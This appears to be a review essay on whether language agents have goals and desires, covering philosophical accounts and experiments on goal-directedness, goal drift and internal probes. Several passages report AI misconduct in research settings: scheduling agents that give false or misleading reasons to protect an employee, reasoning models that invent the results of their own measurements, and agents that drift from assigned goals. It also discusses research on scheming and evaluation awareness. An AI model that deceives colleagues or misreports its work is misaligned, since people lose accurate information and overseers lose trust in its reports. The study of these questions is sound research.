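*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from theories of mind and reaches a much more generous conclusion. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent with a written backstory and a growing file of observations. The runtime prompts a language model to rate the importance of the resident's memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do, and their suggestions became part of the plan.

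Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories, this resident would have beliefs and desires. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On the interpretive view, the resident wants the party if its behaviour makes sense as a rational pursuit of it, and little else connects the resident's many conversations. On theories that require internal representations, the sentences in the memory file can fill that role because they affect what the resident does. The main exceptions are theories that tie beliefs and desires to consciousness. If language agents aren't conscious, they might be only borderline believers on one such theory and have no desires on another.

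Smallville also bears on which system is the agent. All the residents ran on the same model, GPT-3.5, but only one started out with the party as a goal. The desire, if there was one, therefore belonged to the combination of model, memory and runtime, not the model alone.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language agents as normal agents with coherent goals. They argue that even with memory and tools, these agents inherit their models' unpredictability and tendency to make false statements. This is a particular problem for the interpretive argument, which works only if the same beliefs and desires keep predicting what the agent does. But the problem is a matter of degree and may affect some agents much more than others.

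### Learning what leads to what

The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more willing to attribute agency to AI systems than desires. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Supervised learning moves each output toward a correct answer, while reinforcement learning favours outputs that lead to rewards. For example, running tests doesn't fix a program, but a model could learn to run them first because attempts that began that way were rewarded more often. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

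Language agents are harder to classify because they choose actions by querying a model that first learned to predict text. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, summarises Butlin's later test for agency. Under this test, a system is an agent if it can change in response to information about its goals so that its outputs serve those goals better over several steps. A basic language model is a borderline case, while chatbots trained on human ratings and the residents of Smallville qualify with some reservations. The clearest case is Reflexion, in which the agent evaluates its attempts and uses the results in later ones.

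A finished policy that never changes would meet Butlin's test more easily than the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. But a language agent with fixed weights can still change what it does during a run, so the two tests may often give the same result for it.

According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin doubts that the residents of Smallville have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but sees no point in doing so. The urge affects what he does but doesn't seem to give him a reason to do it. Butlin therefore also requires that a system use the goal in practical reasoning, and that it acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them coherent. The residents fail the second requirement because they reflect on their memories but not on their goals. Whether they meet the first depends on what their language model learned in training.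 The model might work out which action would help the party, or it might only continue a story about someone planning one, and these may be hard to tell apart if the model predicts text very well.

### Agents without a unified self

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes people, animals and machines by seven capacities instead of setting a single threshold for agency: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner both rank low on these capacities. Language agents rank higher on planning and choose sub-goals, but people still supply most of their end goals.

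Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. They don't think this rules out agency or legal accountability, because a corporation also lacks a unified psyche but still pursues goals, outlives its members and can pay a fine.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat corporations differently. As Sorbonne Université explains, they deny mental states to anything whose every action results from someone else's beliefs and desires about that action. This rules out puppets and also Microsoft, whose employees decide what it does. It doesn't rule out a language agent, because no designer had a belief about each of its outputs. Both views are coherent, because Chai and Railton are asking what the law can hold accountable, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are asking what has a mind. But in practice the comparison with corporations has a gap. A fine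 works on a company because it has money and people who mind losing it, and today's coding agent has neither.

### Whose control is it?

The table applies the eight criteria for ownership to the caretaker's coding agent. The self-maintenance entries for the model and its runtime follow Barandiaran and Almendros. All other entries are new applications of the criteria, not judgments from the works that proposed them.

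| Criterion | Model alone | Model with its runtime | Assistant character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | No: the prompt supplies the task | Partly: it sets sub-goals | Partly: its trained values may lead it to refuse a task |
| Self-maintenance | No: failure doesn't harm it | No: others supply power and repairs | Perhaps slightly: its earlier replies help to sustain it |
| Internal guidance | Partly: its weights guide it, but so does the prompt | Yes: the stored task guides each step | Unclear: it may be part of what does the guiding |
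| Own categories | Yes: it works in tokens | Yes: the parser adds more | Unclear: it may have no sharp boundary |
| Runtime authority | No: its weights stay fixed | Some: it picks tools and can edit its notes | Unclear: conversation can shift it, but users do much of the pushing |
| No mandate | Doesn't apply: it has no task | No: the caretaker can cancel | No: the caretaker can cancel |
| Causal control | Only once it has a prompt | Probably: a different task leads to different edits | Probably: altering it alters the replies |
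| Endorsement | No | Unclear: it can write that it approves, but this may not reflect what drives it | Unclear, for the same reason |

The character's entry for self-maintenance is the most surprising. The character persists because each reply draws on earlier ones, which makes it at least a little like the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues accept as a source of norms. But the model would keep producing text just as well if another character replaced this one.

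A language model seems to pass Winning's test for a controller easily. Tokens are discrete, so the model sorts its input into kinds and selects from a fixed list of outputs, often around a hundred thousand. A light switch also passes, with two outputs. Winning's conditions also link each category of input to one output, which the switch satisfies. A model that draws its tokens at random can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so it strictly meets this condition only if the runtime always takes the most probable token, a setting that someone else chooses.

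Winning's standard for choosing is much harder to meet, but a language agent comes closer to it than one might expect. The standard requires that the same content can serve as a belief or as a preference. "The boiler goes off at 4 p.m. on Fridays" can enter the coding agent's prompt as the caretaker's request or as a tool's report. An experimenter could present the sentence each way, with everything else unchanged, and check whether the agent edits the program only when the sentence is a request. The agent would also have to recognise when it cannot change the time, for instance because the timetable is read-only. An agent that did both could reasonably be said to choose in Winning's sense, although the caretaker could still call off the task.

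## Experiments on goal pursuit in language agents

Most experiments on whether language agents have goals compare what an agent does with what a goal would lead it to do. A few also look for the goal in the model's internal activity. Nearly all of these experiments assign the goal in the prompt, so they are better at measuring how well an agent pursues a goal than at showing where the goal is located.

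### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns the interpretive view into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. An observer proposes a goal and imagines agents that pursue it at every level of success. At each level, the imagined agent behaves as randomly as that level allows, so the observer assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score is how much better the best-fitting imagined agent predicts the real system than random guessing does. For a single choice,

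score = the highest average, over all β, of log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*).

Here *d* is the choice the system makes, *n* is the number of options, and π_β(*d*) is the probability that the imagined agent with competence β would make that choice.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent does the same, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would get ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because avoiding cheese is just as predictable. A goal that the system can't affect scores zero.

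The only experiments used simulated agents on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent's score fell as the researchers made its moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

A useful test of a language model with this measure needs an outcome outside the model's text, such as the height of a tower or the contents of a share portfolio. If the observer scores the text itself, any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can get the maximum score, because the "goal" of writing exactly that text predicts the reply perfectly.

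### Ability and effort

A mouse that misses the cheese may have little interest in it or a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses toward a given goal:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀).

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it should get if it fully used its relevant abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough to reach 17 cm. If it averages 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

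Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. They first tested abilities separately, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified tower, and then gave the models tasks that combined them. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

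Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues knocked a tower down to see whether the model would rebuild it. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but it did no better than the others when it also had to work out what to build.

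These scores are dated, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, partly on models from 2024, and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own measurements. The distinction between ability and effort still supports accounts like Dung's, on which goal-directedness comes in degrees and a system can have more of it without being more capable overall. But a low score doesn't mean that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would work against careful measuring.

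### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent that starts a task well may later drift from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set one of two goals: maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it toward the other goal without instructing it to change. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit its assigned goal falls under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

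All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, and then return to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

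To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the transcript of the profit phase with one word fragment repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. The more replies they replaced, the worse the agent invested afterwards. This suggests that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

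Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect depends heavily on the task, since nearly all the models recovered after taking over in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first.

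A thermostat set to 20°C would still aim for 20°C if given the records of one set to 15°C. For some language agents, the record of past actions seems to act as part of the reference value. This supports treating the model and its runtime over a whole run as the agent, because the same model can pursue different goals depending on the transcript it receives. It is also relevant to Perrier and Bennett's objection that language agents are too unstable to count as having coherent goals. The assumption that the agent was trying to maximise profit predicted GPT-5.1's behaviour under both pressure and takeover, but it stopped predicting Qwen3-235B's once the transcript included another model's mistakes.

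### Sensitivity to the prompt and runtime

Smaller changes to the prompt can matter too. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini pursued its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built better towers, but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

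Most of these changes altered the agent's task or how much it seemed to matter. An agent should respond to such changes, just as a thermostat should respond when someone turns the dial. Only changes that leave the task the same can provide evidence of fragility. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cites studies in which superficial changes to prompt format altered behaviour. The takeover experiments also provide such evidence, because the assigned goal stayed the same and only the record of earlier actions changed.

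### Looking for the goal inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency from a model's internal activity. They choose three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people what to do.
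- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

For each dimension, they would train a probe, a simple program that reads a quantity from the model's internal activity. They would then add a pattern to that activity to raise or lower the quantity:

new activity = old activity + α*v*,

where *v* is the pattern and α is its strength. A feedback loop would adjust α until the probe's reading matched a chosen setpoint. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could then limit agency in sensitive uses, or insurers could charge more for it. They tested none of this. The method comes from earlier work in which similar probes read and changed a model's representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

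*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard it might be to extend the method to goals. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change its performance. They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The better type of probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. A linear probe, the kind that Boddy and Joseph propose, identified only 39% of squares in the same setting.

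On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. We would expect this if the model was heading for the goal with a slightly wrong map. Some of the matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid.

Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's activity to test whether this would change its moves. Altering one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once at certain places in the text. The study partly supports accounts that explain action by internal representations, because the model carries information about where the goal is, but it does not show that this information causes the model's moves.

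When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave the model a tendency that did not come from the prompt and that competes with its assigned goal, though the tendency may be closer to a habit than a goal.

### The dispute over words

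Researchers often describe results like these in terms of mental states. Menon and colleagues, for example, write that some models may have made "an intentional choice" to abandon their goal, or may not have been aware that it had changed. Their experiment didn't distinguish these possibilities from a tendency to continue a pattern.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that such labels often go further than the evidence. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

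Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. One study concluded that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. They also point out that cover stories can make a result sound worse. A model that wavers between completing a task and obeying a shutdown order sounds dangerous, but it would not if it wavered in the same way between two desserts.

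Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) argue in *Trilemma* that mentalistic words are useful for prediction. In their simulated company, AI agents assign work on behalf of employees. Two employees have each said in private messages that they avoid a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them. One of the two has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Of 140 agents running on open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. The share that revealed the real reason fell from 71% with no instruction about confidentiality to 29% with a general one and 1% with a strong one.

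Taraz and colleagues argue that people can forecast the second half of an agent's run far better if they infer its goal from the first half. They say this usually held in their experiments, but they give no figures for it in the appendix defending their wording. They make no claim about what the agents experience. They count a statement as deceptive if the agent systematically tries to create a false belief, whether or not it intends to.

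The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Summerfield and colleagues accept mentalistic words where an experiment supports them, and ask for evidence that a "deceiving" agent kept an accurate representation of the facts. Taraz and colleagues looked for this evidence in the agents' written reasoning. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had first acknowledged that the claim was false. But 18 of those 20 then reasoned themselves out of that doubt, so it is unclear what they "believed" when they sent the message. The case for the word "goal" is stronger, because the agents kept working toward the same result even as their reasons changed.

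### One excuse in three vocabularies

Another experiment in *Trilemma* makes the choice of words easier to test. A colleague named George asks whether Alice is free for a task at 4 p.m. Bob, whom Alice wants to avoid, then proposes a meeting at 4 p.m., his only free time. Alice's agent can accept George's request and use it as an excuse to turn Bob down. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did so in eight of ten runs, presenting the commitment to George as fixed. In control runs where Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually asked George to reschedule.

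| Vocabulary | Description | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless | When the input contains Alice's messages about Bob, the model gives a high probability to text that cites the 4 p.m. commitment | Rewording the messages without changing their meaning may change how often the excuse appears |
| Control | The system holds the number of meetings between Alice and Bob at zero | Once someone has measured how strongly the system resists pressure, that strength predicts how much more pressure it takes to make a meeting happen |
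| Mentalistic | The agent wants to keep Alice away from Bob and wants colleagues to think that George's task can't move | If colleagues already know that George can move, the agent will look for a different excuse |

If George withdraws his request, both the control and mentalistic versions predict that the agent will find another way to avoid the meeting, but the mindless version in the table does not. A complete account of the model's computation would also predict this, but nobody has one.

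Only the mentalistic version predicts that the excuse depends on what colleagues know. The control version would make the same prediction if it included a second reference value, at which the agent tries to hold the colleagues' beliefs steady. But it would then treat the agent as tracking what other people believe, which is much of what "deceive" was supposed to add.

The control runs rule out one simple mechanism, a habit of citing any appointment that clashes with a meeting, but they don't distinguish between the other descriptions. Researchers could test those by varying whether Bob has seen George offer to move his task. If GPT-5.6 Sol's agent used the excuse just as often in both cases, "wants colleagues to think" would add nothing to the control description.

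### Model, prompt or transcript?

Menon and colleagues came close to testing where an agent's goal resides. They had an agent trade for profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched.

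The new prompt clearly did not determine the goal of the models that failed to switch. Their goal could have come from the transcript, which still contained 15 rounds of trading for profit, or from a leaning toward profit in the models themselves. The test changed the goal in only one direction, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A better experiment would vary each possible source of the agent's goal separately. Researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for high profits and the other for low emissions. They would test each copy with three prompts (one asking for profit, one asking for low emissions and one naming no goal), two transcripts of earlier trading (one for each goal) and two runtimes that store memory and format tools differently, giving 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The runtimes must not repeat the goal at each step, because that could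 keep the agent pursuing it after the prompt had changed.

If the copy trained on emissions put about 90% of its money into low-emission companies whichever goal the prompt gave, and the other copy put in about 20%, the difference would come from the model. If both copies instead invested 90% when the prompt asked for low emissions and 20% when it asked for profit, the goal would come from the prompt. A mixed result would show how much the model and the prompt each contribute.

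The copy trained on emissions might still have learned only a habit of buying shares in solar companies. To check, the researchers could change the facts, as psychologists do when they make a rat's food unpleasant, by having a solar company start running its factories on coal. An agent with only the habit would keep buying the company's shares, while one with the goal of low emissions would sell them after reading the new figures, even if the prompt named no goal and every earlier trade in the transcript was a purchase of solar shares.
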